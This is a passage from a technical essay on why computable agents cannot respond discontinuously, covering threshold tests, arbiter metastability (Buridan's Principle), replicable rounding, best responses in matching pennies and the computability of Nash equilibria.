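The continuity theorem assumes that the opponent can be any program that always returns an answer, including one that runs the agent. A designer might instead require opponents to be written in a language in which every program halts, such as the language of *primitive recursive* programs. In these programs, the number of times a loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts.

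When all opponents are primitive recursive, an agent that reads source code can always halt, respond only to behaviour, and still respond discontinuously. One such agent uses the property from Hoyrup's example, but with only the primitive recursive programs numbered. It can run every candidate to the end, so it can tell if none of them matches, in which case it defects. It cooperates with an opponent that always plays C, but no finite number of Cs guarantees cooperation. Hoyrup fully describes the semidecidable properties of primitive recursive opponents. They all come from finite observations and conditions of this kind on the length of the shortest matching program.

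The theorem's proof fails here because Q has to run the agent in an open-ended search, which a primitive recursive program cannot do. But the designer's original aim, to cooperate with exactly the programs that always play C, remains impossible even against these weaker opponents, because P runs the agent for only *t* steps in round *t*, so it can be primitive recursive.

Even where code reveals nothing more in principle, reading it might save time. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) studies this question for Boolean circuits, which compute functions from *n* bits to one bit. Barak and colleagues proposed the Black-Box Hypothesis: an efficient algorithm can decide a property of such functions from a circuit only if another efficient algorithm can decide it by querying the function, given a bound on the circuit's size. A simple test case is whether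 the function ever outputs 1. A classical algorithm that can only query the function needs a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ to decide this.

Proving the hypothesis would be very hard, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. Barak and colleagues showed that a version in which the algorithm must be correct only on certain inputs is false if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Impagliazzo and colleagues left the main hypothesis open but showed that some kinds of counterexample would give a faster algorithm for the test case.

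### Extending the theorem to other inputs

An agent may have to respond to inputs other than sequences of moves or real numbers, so it matters which spaces of inputs have a continuity theorem. Tseitin's proof requires a computable list of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space. Moschovakis weakened this requirement in 1964. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021) describes his result as the only known effective continuity theorem for a more general class of metric spaces. Rauzy replaces the list with two other conditions.

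The first, which Rauzy calls a Markov condition, is that if a program can find members of a set as close as desired to an input *x* outside the set, then no reader of code can halt on *x* and run forever on every member of the set. Rauzy derives this from the halting problem for metric spaces in which a program can compute limits. Let *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂, … be members of the set that converge quickly to *x*. For any program *e*, another program can list these members one by one while running *e*, and repeat the current member forever if *e* halts. The limit of the list is *x* if *e* never halts, and a member of the set if it does. A reader that halted on *x* but on no member of the set could therefore confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never halts, which is impossible.

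Primitive recursive opponents violate this condition. The agent that exploits their weakness can distinguish an opponent that always plays C from other opponents that resemble it for arbitrarily long and that a program can find.

The second condition is that whenever a semidecidable set has members arbitrarily close to *x*, a program can find such members. If both conditions hold, every computable function from these inputs to a metric space, such as the space of actions or of probabilities, is continuous. Friedberg's example does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem does not cover an agent whose only possible signal is to halt.

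Rauzy's theorem shows that the response is continuous, but unlike Tseitin's, it gives no way to compute how much of the input is enough. Rauzy also leaves open whether the second condition holds for the space of marked groups, whose points are groups with a chosen list of generators. Many earlier continuity theorems do not apply to that space.

### Responding to the text

An agent can escape the constraint by responding to how the other program is written. For example, it can cooperate if the code contains no instruction to play D, and defect otherwise. This agent always halts and never cooperates with a program that will play D. However, it also defects against programs that contain the instruction but never run it, even though they behave exactly like programs it cooperates with. CliqueBot is stricter and cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

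A more sophisticated analysis of the code would recognise more of the harmless programs, but never all of them. Suppose an agent halts on every program that always answers, cooperates with at least one program that always plays C, and never cooperates with a program that plays D in some round. The agent cannot cooperate with P, the program that waits for the agent's verdict, because P would then play D. So the agent defects, and P plays C forever, just like the program the agent cooperates with. Adding a special rule for P produces a different agent, and the recursion theorem then provides a new program that waits for that agent's verdict.

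## Does the constraint bind machines with finite inputs?

Every result so far involves something infinite: a real number, an endless stream of moves, or a program that may run forever. Physical computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and the constraint rules out nothing on such inputs. If an agent's whole input is one 64-bit number, the agent can read all 64 bits before acting. Every function from these numbers to actions is then continuous, and a large enough lookup table could compute it.

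### What exact inputs allow

This objection is correct for an agent that receives exact numbers. If the other agent's probability of cooperating arrives as a fraction *a*/*b*, the agent can follow the 0.9 instruction by checking whether 10*a* is at least 9*b*. It can also tell whether two actions are equally good when all payoffs and probabilities are fractions, because the expected payoffs are then fractions too.

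Sometimes an agent can calculate the exact probability that another program cooperates. Suppose the other program always halts and tosses a coin at most 10 times. The agent can run it on all 1,024 sequences of tosses, and if 922 of them lead to cooperation, the probability is exactly 922/1,024, or just over 0.9. With 100 tosses, an exact answer still exists, but there are about 10³⁰ sequences, which is too many to run.

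Rounded numbers are less helpful because two calculations of the same probability can give different results. The binary expansion of 0.9 never ends, so a computer stores a nearby number instead. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.8 + 0.1 gives the same stored number as 0.9, but 0.7 + 0.2 gives the next number below it. Suppose an agent cooperates when its opponent's probability of cooperating is at least 0.9, and it calculates that probability by adding the probabilities of two ways the opponent can come to cooperate. The agent cooperates if they are 0.8 and 0.1 but defects if they are 0.7 and 0.2, although the total is 0.9 in both cases. The comparison with the threshold is exact, but the rounded sum depends on which probabilities the agent added, just as an action can depend on the name of a real number.

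So the constraint's effect depends on where the finite input comes from. If it comes from observation, the impossibility at the threshold becomes a need for more observations as the other agent's behaviour gets closer to the threshold.

### How many plays does it take?

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability 0.89, independently in each play. An agent watches *n* plays and cooperates if the observed rate is at least 0.9. It makes a mistake only if the number of cooperative plays exceeds its expected value by at least 0.01*n*.

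Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an excess. In the form given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, it applies to independent random variables *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ, each between *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. If *S*ₙ is their sum, then for any *t* > 0

P(*S*ₙ − E[*S*ₙ] ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*t*² / Σ(*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²).

Each play counts as 0 or 1, so the sum on the right is *n*. With *t* = 0.01*n*, the bound becomes exp(−0.0002*n*). It falls to 0.05 when *n* reaches ln 20 / 0.0002, so 14,979 plays are enough. The same number is enough for an opponent at 0.91.

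In general, for a distance Δ from the threshold and an error probability δ, the bound gives *n* = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

| Distance from threshold | Plays for an error below 5% | Plays for an error below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 691 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 69,078 |
| 0.001 | about 1.5 million | about 6.9 million |

Making the agent far more reliable requires less than five times as many plays, while moving the opponent ten times closer to the threshold requires a hundred times as many. The task is much easier for an agent that receives approximations with guaranteed error bounds. Against an opponent at 0.89, it needs to read only as far as *q*₈, and moving the opponent ten times closer to the threshold adds three or four terms.

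Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative number of plays because it covers every possible probability. By the usual normal approximation, about 2,650 plays would be enough for a probability near 0.9, and about 6,800 for one near one half. But Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, study how to tell whether an unknown average lies above or below a fixed threshold, and for this task any method needs an expected number of samples at least proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the average and the threshold. This holds even if Δ is known beforehand. If it is not known, a theorem of Farrell from 1964 adds a factor of ln ln(1/Δ) to the bound for some arbitrarily small distances. This factor grows very slowly, from about 1.5 at a distance of 0.01 to about 2.6 at one millionth.

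Chen and Li are right to exclude an average exactly at the threshold. Suppose an agent may watch indefinitely and is right with probability at least 95% against every opponent below or above 0.9. The probability that it has cooperated by the *n*-th play varies continuously with the opponent's probability, so the earlier argument about coin flips applies. Against an opponent at exactly 0.9, the agent cooperates with probability at most 5% and defects with probability at most 5%, so it watches forever with probability at least 90%.

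### Buridan's Principle

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argues in *Buridan's Principle*, which he first wrote in 1984, that no physical device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a bounded time if its input has a continuous range of values. By this argument, a machine that works with bits cannot be guaranteed to turn every measurement into definite bits promptly.

The name comes from the old problem of a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The bales are at 0 and 1, and *A*ₜ(*x*) is the position at time *t* of a donkey that starts at *x*. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. If the laws of physics make *A*ₜ(*x*) continuous in *x*, it also takes every value between 0 and 1. So for every time *t*, including one late enough for the donkey to starve, there are starting points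 from which it is still between the bales.

The constraint can hold for an electronic switch even though the switch always ends up in one of two separate states. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, a paper from 1976, explain this by treating the device's whole output over time as a single object. Suppose the device announces its decision with a positive or a negative pulse. Over any fixed period, a pulse that comes late enough looks the same as no pulse. One can therefore pass continuously from an early positive pulse to an early negative one by delaying the positive pulse without limit, passing through the output with no pulse, and then bringing the negative pulse forward. Requiring a decision by a deadline would remove this path, but a continuous device maps a connected set of inputs to a connected set of outputs, so it must miss the deadline on some inputs.

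Computers contain many such devices, called *arbiters*. An arbiter might decide whether a keyboard signal arrived before or after a tick of the processor's clock. If the two nearly coincide, the circuit can linger between its two stable states, a condition called *metastability*. In Lamport's example, a computer represents 0 by zero volts and 1 by five volts. Some circuits may read a wire at 2.5 volts as 0, and others may read it as 1.

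Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, calculates how long the delay must be. His idealised arbiter decides which of two buttons someone pressed first. Its state *x* starts at 0, rises at speed 1 while only the first button is pressed, and falls at speed 1 while only the second is. Once both are pressed, *x* changes at the rate *Lx*, where *L* is a constant of the circuit. A lead of ε seconds therefore grows exponentially, and *x* reaches the level that counts as a decision after about ln(1/ε)/*L* seconds. If both buttons are pressed at the same instant, *x* stays at 0 forever. Branicky proves that no deterministic device with finite amplification can improve on this logarithmic growth.

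Logarithmic growth makes the problem manageable for engineers. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) gives the probability that a metastable circuit has not settled after time *t* as e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is typically a tiny fraction of a clock cycle. In one example, a circuit becomes metastable two million times a second, but with one clock cycle to settle, it fails on average once in 4 × 10²⁹ years. At low voltage and high temperature, a standard design with two storage stages can fail about once a minute, and a design with four stages about once in 1,000 years. An agent that learns from another agent's moves has no such easy remedy, because the number of moves it must observe grows with the inverse square of the distance instead of the logarithm.

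### Attempts to avoid the delay

A special action for hard cases does not avoid Buridan's Principle, though people who first hear of the principle often suggest one. A driver who stops at a railway crossing when unable to decide whether there is time to cross must still decide whether the case is hard. Branicky's proof likewise covers an arbiter with a third output that means "I don't know". Lamport's online note on *Buridan's Principle* mentions a 2008 newspaper proposal to settle very close elections by a coin toss. Although votes are whole numbers, the proposal has a similar flaw, since the candidates could go to court over whether the result was close enough for a toss.

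Noise does not help either. Random vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but Lamport points out that they are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to knock it off. Engineers also tried more complicated circuits, but according to an early report, *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem*, these often obscured the problem and never solved it.

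Some quantum measurements have only discrete results, which might let a machine avoid the constraint. Lamport has no general argument against this, but he considers one device that can fail. It reads a bit from the spin of an electron, using a magnet to deflect the electron towards one of two detectors. To finish in bounded time, the device must confine the electron to a bounded region at the start. By the uncertainty principle, the electron's speed then has no upper limit, so it may fly between the detectors before the magnet has deflected it enough.

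Other suggestions work by giving something up. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop, then take as long as necessary to choose a side. Someone who cannot choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each, which is equivalent to a ramp. A driver could also always wait for the train, even if it is an hour away, which is a constant response.

Ordinary digital computation avoids the problem because the voltage of a stored bit lies in one of two separate ranges, and the computer does not read the bit while it is changing. The problem returns when a signal arrives from outside at an arbitrary moment, because the computer may read it during a change.

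That danger remains even when the circuit is described in purely discrete terms. In *A new explanation of the glitch phenomenon*, Anderson and Gouda (1991) prove that, under mild conditions, perfect arbiters are also impossible in a discrete model of circuits without a common clock. This contradicts a long-standing conjecture that the impossibility came from continuity. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) adds a third value, M for metastable, to 0 and 1. It changes an input one bit at a time, always through M, to recover Marino's theorem that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability.

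Buridan's Principle is still less secure than the theorem about programs, because it depends on an assumption about physics. *Universal Computation and Other Capabilities of Hybrid and Continuous Dynamical Systems*, also by Branicky, uses the example of an arbiter to show that some idealised systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches are strictly more powerful than ordinary continuous ones. Lamport adds that no experiment can prove that a decision takes unbounded time, since an arbiter that is undecided after a week might always decide within a year. In practice, the principle means that a decision will occasionally take much longer than expected.

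### Timeouts and rounding

A designer who needs a timely answer can set a deadline. For example, the agent watches exactly 15,000 plays and cooperates if the observed rate is at least 0.9. This agent always acts on time, but two copies can disagree, as they can with an overlapping test.

Let *c* be the probability that the agent cooperates with a given opponent. It is below 5% for an opponent at 0.89 and above 95% for one at 0.91, and it varies continuously in between, so it equals one half for some opponent near 0.9. Two copies of the agent that watch separate plays disagree with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*), which is one half for that opponent. Watching more plays narrows the range of opponents over which the copies often disagree, but there is always one against which they disagree half the time. If the copies represent the two sides of a bargain, they may interpret the same terms differently.

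Rounding has the same effect. If agents round their estimates to the nearest tenth, 0.899 and 0.901 both become 0.9, but 0.849 becomes 0.8 and 0.851 becomes 0.9, so the jump has moved from 0.9 to 0.85.

Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) prove in *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* that no method of estimation avoids this. Suppose that agents watch 1,000 plays each and that, for every opponent, there is one accurate estimate that each agent reports with probability at least 2/3. If two opponents' probabilities of cooperating differ by 0.0001, the probability of any report differs by at most 0.1 between them. Against the second opponent, an agent therefore reports the usual estimate for the first with probability at least 2/3 − 0.1, and the usual estimate for the second with probability at least 2/3. These add up to more than 1, so the two estimates must be the same.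 After 10,000 such steps, the agents have the same usual estimate for an opponent that never cooperates and one that always does, so it cannot be accurate for both.

An agent can limit itself to two possible answers by estimating a probability to within half a rounding step and then rounding. When agents estimate *d* probabilities at once, such as the opponent's behaviour in *d* different situations, rounding each separately can produce up to 2ᵈ different lists. Dixon and colleagues reduce this to *d* + 1 and prove that *d* is impossible. For two probabilities, their rounding cells are like bricks in a wall, where at most three meet at any point, compared with four squares at each corner of an ordinary grid. These cells require more accurate estimates than a grid does, and *Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2023) shows that other partitions can reduce the required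 accuracy only slightly. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting the possible lists to *d* + 1 takes *d* times as many observations as ordinary estimation, up to logarithmic factors.

Conflicting readings of the same signal can damage hardware. Ginosar describes a spacecraft that burnt out its power supply during ground tests because two circuits had read the same signal separately, and one settled on 1 and the other on 0. A deadline can itself cause such a conflict. *Quantum-mechanical motion and the stillness of experimental records* describes a clock tick that cuts off an arriving signal. The weakened pulse can leave the recording device metastable, so that one reading of the record gives 0 and another gives 1.

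Agents that cannot share a single reading can share random bits instead. Dixon and colleagues show that a short shared random string is enough for the agents to give the same answer with high probability. For example, two agents could use the string to pick a common threshold *T* uniformly at random between 0.85 and 0.95. If their readings differ by 0.002, they disagree only if *T* falls between the readings, which happens with probability at most 2%. However, an opponent that knows *T* can cooperate with a probability close to *T*, and then the agents may again disagree half the time. The agents must therefore keep the string secret or draw it after the opponent has committed to its program.

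## Can an agent always play a best response?

A computable agent cannot always play a best response in matching pennies, even if it can learn its opponent's probability of showing heads to any desired accuracy. Game theory, however, usually assumes that a player who knows how the others will play chooses a best response.

Let *p* be the probability that the opponent shows heads, and let the agent be the row player, who wins if the coins match. Let *b*(*p*) be the probability that the agent shows heads. A best response requires *b*(*p*) = 0 for every *p* below 1/2 and *b*(*p*) = 1 for every *p* above it. Every strategy is a best response at *p* = 1/2, but a continuous *b* would have to equal both 0 and 1 there. So no continuous function picks a best response for every *p*.

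### Letting the name decide

This proof covers only agents whose response depends on *p* alone. An agent's response could also depend on the name of *p*, as in the relaxed version of the 0.9 instruction. But in that version both actions were correct over the whole range from 0.8 to 0.9, whereas in matching pennies both are correct only when *p* is exactly 1/2.

Suppose a program reads a name of *p* and writes approximations to *r*, the probability that it will show heads. We give it the name 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, … until it writes an approximation with an error of at most 1/4. Let *q*₀ to *q*_N be the terms it has read by then. These terms also begin a name of 1/2 − 2⁻ᴺ and a name of 1/2 + 2⁻ᴺ, so we can continue the input with either. If the approximation is at least 1/2, then *r* is at least 1/4, and we continue with the name of 1/2 − 2⁻ᴺ. The only best response is then to always show tails, which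 requires *r* = 0. If the approximation is below 1/2, then *r* is below 3/4, and we continue with the name of 1/2 + 2⁻ᴺ. The only best response is then to always show heads, which requires *r* = 1.

The argument also works for an agent that tosses coins and simply acts. If it halts with probability 1 on the name 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …, it shows one of the two sides, say heads, with probability at least 1/2. Some finite prefix of the name already makes this probability greater than 0.49. After that prefix, *p* may still turn out to be slightly below 1/2, in which case heads is the wrong side and the agent shows it with probability greater than 0.49.

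Seeing the opponent's source code doesn't help a deterministic agent either. As with the 0.9 instruction, an opponent can run the agent on the opponent's own code. The opponent's *p* is then 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ if the agent shows heads after *k* steps, 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ if the agent shows tails, and 1/2 if the agent never acts. This defeats even agents whose choice depends on how the code is written.

### Choosing the larger of two payoffs

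Crook and Pauly point out that the difficulty arises even without an opponent, in a game with one player and two actions whose payoffs *a* and *b* are real numbers. The player has to name an action whose payoff is at least as large as the other's, and if the payoffs are equal, either answer is correct. Matching pennies is the case *a* = 2*p* − 1 for heads and *b* = 1 − 2*p* for tails. Conversely, an agent that always played a best response in matching pennies could compare any two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 1 in the same way. It would set *p* = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2, which makes heads a best response exactly when *a* is at least *b*.

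This task is a form of LLPO, the lesser limited principle of omniscience. Brattka and colleagues match it with a principle of the same name in constructive mathematics, where proving "A or B" requires proving A or proving B. The principle states that if an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s contains at most one 1, then either all the even places or all the odd places contain only 0s. This is true in ordinary mathematics, but someone who has read a million 0s still cannot name a half of the sequence that is certain to contain no 1. *Dividing by zero* (2016) gives the equivalent task of choosing one of two options when the only information is that one of them may later turn out to be wrong.

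The digits of π give a Brouwer-style example. Let the opponent's *p* be 1/2 unless a run of a hundred 7s occurs somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. If the first such run starts at place *k*, let *p* be 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ when *k* is even and 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ when *k* is odd. Anyone can compute *p* to any accuracy by computing enough digits. But in a random sequence of digits, the first run of this length would typically appear around place 10¹⁰⁰, far beyond any digit of π computed so far, so no one knows a best response to this opponent. One of two trivial programs, "always heads" or "always tails", plays a best response, but the impossibility result is about a single program that has to find a best response to every opponent.

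*How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly, 2009) proves the equivalence for any number of actions. In the general form of LLPO, the input is a list of *n* sequences, at least one of which consists only of 0s, and the task is to name one that does. To turn payoffs into sequences, a program writes 0s for each action until the approximations show that some other action has a higher payoff, and then writes a 1. The sequences without a 1 belong to the best actions. To turn sequences into payoffs, the program gives each action a payoff of 0 and lowers it slightly if a symbol other than 0 appears in its sequence.

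Pauly also shows that a program can choose among *n* + 1 actions by making *n* comparisons at once, each between two numbers. With three actions, it compares the first payoff with the larger of the other two, and the second with the third.

The *Weihrauch degree* of such a task measures how far it is from being computable. One task reduces to another if a program could solve the first with a single call to a device that solves the second. Two tasks have the same degree if each reduces to the other. *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* (2009) proves that LLPO reduces to LPO, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains a 1, but that LPO does not reduce to LLPO. So an agent that could test whether *p* is exactly 1/2 could always play a best response, but a device that finds best responses would not enable it to perform that test.

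The same paper proves that LLPO does not help with tasks that have only one correct answer for each input. If a program can solve such a task by calling LLPO, even infinitely many times in parallel, another program can solve it without any calls. A device that always named a best action would therefore not let an agent follow the 0.9 instruction. When the other agent's probability is exactly 0.9, the device could name either action, but the instruction requires the agent to cooperate.

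### The best payoff is computable

The agent's highest possible payoff in matching pennies is the larger of 2*p* − 1 and 1 − 2*p*, which is |2*p* − 1|. This function is continuous in *p*, and the agent can compute it to within 2⁻ⁿ by reading *q*ₙ₊₁. So the agent can find out how much a best response would earn without finding out which side to show.

The same distinction appears throughout optimisation. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (Boche, Pohl and Poor, 2025) starts from two known facts about computable continuous functions on a box. A single machine can compute the minimum value of any such function, and if only one point achieves the minimum, that point is computable too. Likewise, an agent can play a best response when it is unique. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. In matching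 pennies, an agent that knows *p* is not exactly 1/2 can read approximations to *p* until they exclude 1/2, although it cannot tell in advance how long this will take.

For cases with several minimisers, Boche and colleagues construct a function of two variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂. When either variable is held fixed, the function's graph consists of two or three straight pieces. For a given *x*₂, the best *x*₁ is 1 if *x*₂ is negative and −1 if *x*₂ is positive. If *x*₂ is 0, every number from −1 to 1 is equally good. This is the best response in matching pennies, written in different notation. They prove that no computable function of *x*₂ always stays within a fixed distance smaller than 1 of the best *x*₁. Always answering 0 stays within a distance of 1. In matching pennies, this corresponds to always tossing a fair coin, which is never more than 1/2 away from the correct probability of heads.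 No computable policy does better by this measure.

*Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) proves a general version. Under mild conditions, if the best choice jumps by a distance κ at some point, no computable function approximates it everywhere with an error below κ/2. The paper's examples include neural networks, investment portfolios and linear programs, and in several of them the optimal value is still computable. A method that converges to the best choice may therefore have no computable rule for stopping once it is close enough. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (Huffmann and Boche, 2025) likewise shows that in lossy compression, the lowest rate for encoding a source within a given error tolerance is usually computable, but the encoding probabilities that achieve it are in general not.

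Huffmann and Boche credit Specker with first showing that a computable function can have a maximiser that is not computable. This failure is more severe than the one in matching pennies, because a computable payoff function on a continuum of actions may reach its maximum only at numbers that no program can compute. When there are finitely many actions, some program can at least print the best one, as in the example with π.

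### Approximate best responses

An agent that accepts a small loss can always act. Suppose it has an estimate of *p* with an error of at most *d*, and shows heads if the estimate is at least 1/2 and tails otherwise. It picks the worse side only if *p* and the estimate lie on different sides of 1/2, which means *p* is within *d* of 1/2. The expected payoffs of heads and tails differ by 4|*p* − 1/2|, so the agent's expected loss from the mistake is at most 4*d*. With *d* = 0.01 the loss is at most 0.04, in a game where each player wins or loses 1. Reading as far as *q*₇ gives that accuracy, and reading as far as *q*₂₂ brings the loss below one millionth.

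The loss is also small for an agent that has only watched its opponent play. Suppose it has seen *n* independent plays and shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often. Against an opponent at distance Δ from 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of choosing the wrong side by exp(−2Δ²*n*), and the loss from choosing wrong is 4Δ. The expected loss is therefore at most 4Δ exp(−2Δ²*n*). This bound is largest when Δ = 1/(2√*n*), where it is about 1.21/√*n*. After 1,000 plays, the agent loses less than 0.04 on average against any opponent. It may still be very unsure which side of 1/2 the opponent is on, but only if the opponent is so close to 1/2 that choosing wrong loses little.

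Both rules can treat two opponents with the same *p* differently. A designer who wants the response to depend only on *p* can use a ramp or a *logit response*. Economists use the logit response to model people, whose choices tend to become more random as the options become more equal. In matching pennies it shows heads with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−γ(4*p* − 2))),

where 4*p* − 2 is the advantage of heads over tails and γ controls how sharply the agent responds. At *p* = 1/2 the agent tosses a fair coin. As γ grows, the curve approaches the exact best response, but it remains continuous for every finite γ. Its largest loss is about 0.28/γ.

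| Rule | Largest loss against any opponent | Loss at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate *p* to within 0.01, then pick a side | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ramp from 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Logit response with γ = 7 | about 0.04 | about 0.02 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0.2 |

The logit agent loses a little even when one side is clearly better, because it still shows the other side with a small probability. The ramp avoids this loss, but it is steeper, so an error in the estimate of *p* can grow fiftyfold in its output, compared with sevenfold in the logit response.

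### How much does continuity cost?

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant posed the *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, which requires agents to respond continuously to what they observe. A commenter objected that this makes them behave unusually. If the opponents include agents that each show heads with a fixed probability, and this probability can vary continuously from agent to agent, then the best response jumps at 0.5. Continuous agents therefore "can't play perfect Matching Pennies at the very least".

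The objection is correct, but dropping the continuity requirement would not let a designer write a better program. A computable agent that responds only to *p* is continuous anyway, and one that also responds to the name of *p* still cannot always play a best response near the tie.

Another comment in the discussion suggests a way to measure how much the agent loses. An agent's *modulus of continuity* limits how much its output can change when its input changes slightly, and a more powerful agent may have a looser limit. In matching pennies, we can calculate how the loss depends on this limit. Suppose the agent's probability of showing heads changes by at most *L* times the change in *p*, where *L* is at least 1/2, and suppose that at *p* = 1/2 it shows heads with probability at most 1/2. Against an opponent with *p* = 1/2 + 1/(4*L*), it shows heads with probability at most 3/4. Heads is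 better than tails by 1/*L* there, so the agent loses at least 1/(4*L*). If it favours heads at *p* = 1/2 instead, it loses at least as much against an opponent with *p* = 1/2 − 1/(4*L*).

The ramp from 0.49 to 0.51 has *L* = 50 and a largest loss of 0.005, so it achieves this bound exactly. Doubling the slope halves the unavoidable loss. In repeated play against an opponent with a fixed *p*, an agent that reads the approximation *q*₈ before the first round and one more term before each later round loses less than 0.04 in total, however long the game lasts. These calculations take *p* as given, so they do not cover two best responders who try to predict each other.

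The agent loses little because the best response jumps exactly where the two actions earn the same payoff. At a threshold that a designer chooses for other reasons, the payoffs may differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that follows the 0.9 instruction and misjudges an opponent at 0.8999 cooperates when it should defect. This mistake changes its own expected payoff by 1 and the other player's by 2, no matter how close the opponent is to 0.9.

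## Can agents compute an equilibrium?

A best response takes the other players' strategies as given. Agents that know only the payoffs have to work out everyone's strategy at once, and game theorists usually predict that rational players will arrive at a Nash equilibrium. Crook and Pauly point out that if each agent can work out its own part of an equilibrium, the agents together can compute the whole equilibrium. So if no program can find equilibria, computable agents cannot always reach one by reasoning.

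### Integer payoffs

If the payoffs are integers, a program can find an equilibrium. In a two-player game, it tries every choice of which actions each player uses with positive probability. For each choice, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, which the program can solve exactly. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so at least one choice works.

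The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of actions, and no one knows an efficient method. The two-player problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, and it probably has no efficient algorithm. With more players, the problem is complete for the class FIXP, which Crook and Pauly describe as a similar obstacle.

More players also make the probabilities more complicated. A two-player game with integer payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. But Orzech and Rinard (2026) prove in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities* that for every *n* ≥ 4, some *n*-player game with two actions per player has a single equilibrium, in which each probability is a root of an integer polynomial of degree !*n* but not of any with lower degree. Here !*n* is the number of ways to rearrange *n* objects so that none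 stays in its place, which is 9 for four players and 1,334,961 for ten. None of the polynomial's coefficients is zero, so writing it down takes space proportional to !*n*. (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found most of the proof.) A program can still approximate these probabilities to any accuracy, so such equilibria are computable but hard to compute.

### Real payoffs

If the payoffs are given as approximations, no program can always find an equilibrium. This is already true with one player and two actions, where the task is LLPO. A second player adds another difficulty, which appears in a version of matching pennies where the column player wins if the coins match. The payoffs depend on two numbers, *s* ≥ 0 and *t* between 0 and 1.

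| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | −*s*(1 − *t*), *s*(1 − *t*) | 0, 0 |
| Tails | 0, 0 | −*st*, *st* |

Let *x* be the probability that the row player shows heads. The column player expects *x* · *s*(1 − *t*) from heads and (1 − *x*) · *st* from tails, so heads is better by *s*·*x* − *s*·*t*. In equilibrium this difference must be 0. If it were positive, the column player would always show heads and the row player would always show tails, so *x* would be 0 and the difference would not be positive. If it were negative, the column player would always show tails and the row player would always show heads, so *x* would be 1 and the difference would not be negative.

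Every equilibrium therefore satisfies *s*·*x* = *s*·*t*. If *s* is positive, *x* must equal *t*. If *s* is 0, all payoffs are 0 and any *x* will do.

A program that received *t* could just answer *t*, but the payoffs only give it approximations to *s* and *s*·*t*. To find *t*, it has to divide *s*·*t* by *s*, which it can't do until it has established that *s* is positive. If *s* is one millionth, the program has to read about twenty terms before it can distinguish *t* = 0.3 from *t* = 0.8, or either from a game with *s* = 0. If *s* is 0, it would wait forever, so at some point it must answer without knowing whether *s* is positive. Suppose it has read only zeros up to the *N*-th term and writes that *x* is within 0.1 of 0.5. The same zeros also begin a name of the game with *s* = 2⁻ᴺ and *t* = 0.9, for which this answer is wrong because equilibrium requires *x* = 0.9.

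Approximate equilibria are computable. A program can round every payoff to a fraction within ε/2 of it and solve the rounded game exactly. If the players use that solution in the original game, none of them can gain more than ε by switching strategies. However, the solution may be far from any exact equilibrium. When *s* is one millionth and *t* = 1, a row player who never shows heads can gain at most one millionth by switching, but the row player always shows heads in every exact equilibrium.

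### All-or-Unique Choice

The difficulty in this example is called *All-or-Unique Choice*. At first, every number between 0 and 1 is a correct answer. That may never change, or the program may at some point learn that only one number is correct, and which one it is. Formally, the input is a list of intervals that the answer must avoid, which leaves either all of [0,1] or a single number.

To compare this task with finding equilibria, we need the exact form of the reductions that define Weihrauch degrees, called *Weihrauch reductions*. A task *f* reduces to a task *g* if there are computable functions *H* and *K* such that, for every function *G* that solves *g*, the function

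*p* ↦ *K*(*p*, *G*(*H*(*p*)))

solves *f*. Here *H* translates a name *p* of an input for *f* into a question for *g*, and *K* turns any correct answer into an answer for *f*, with *p* still available.

All-or-Unique Choice reduces to finding equilibria. As long as every number is allowed, *H* writes zeros as approximations to *s* and *s*·*t*. If it learns after *k* terms that only *t* is allowed, it continues with *s* = 2⁻ᵏ and *s*·*t* = 2⁻ᵏ*t*, which are consistent with the zeros it has already written. It fills in the payoff table from these numbers, and *K* reads *x* off the equilibrium. *Dividing by zero* uses essentially the same argument to show that All-or-Unique Choice is equivalent to *robust division*. This is the task of dividing *a* by *b*, where 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, and any number from 0 to 1 is allowed as the answer if *b* is 0.

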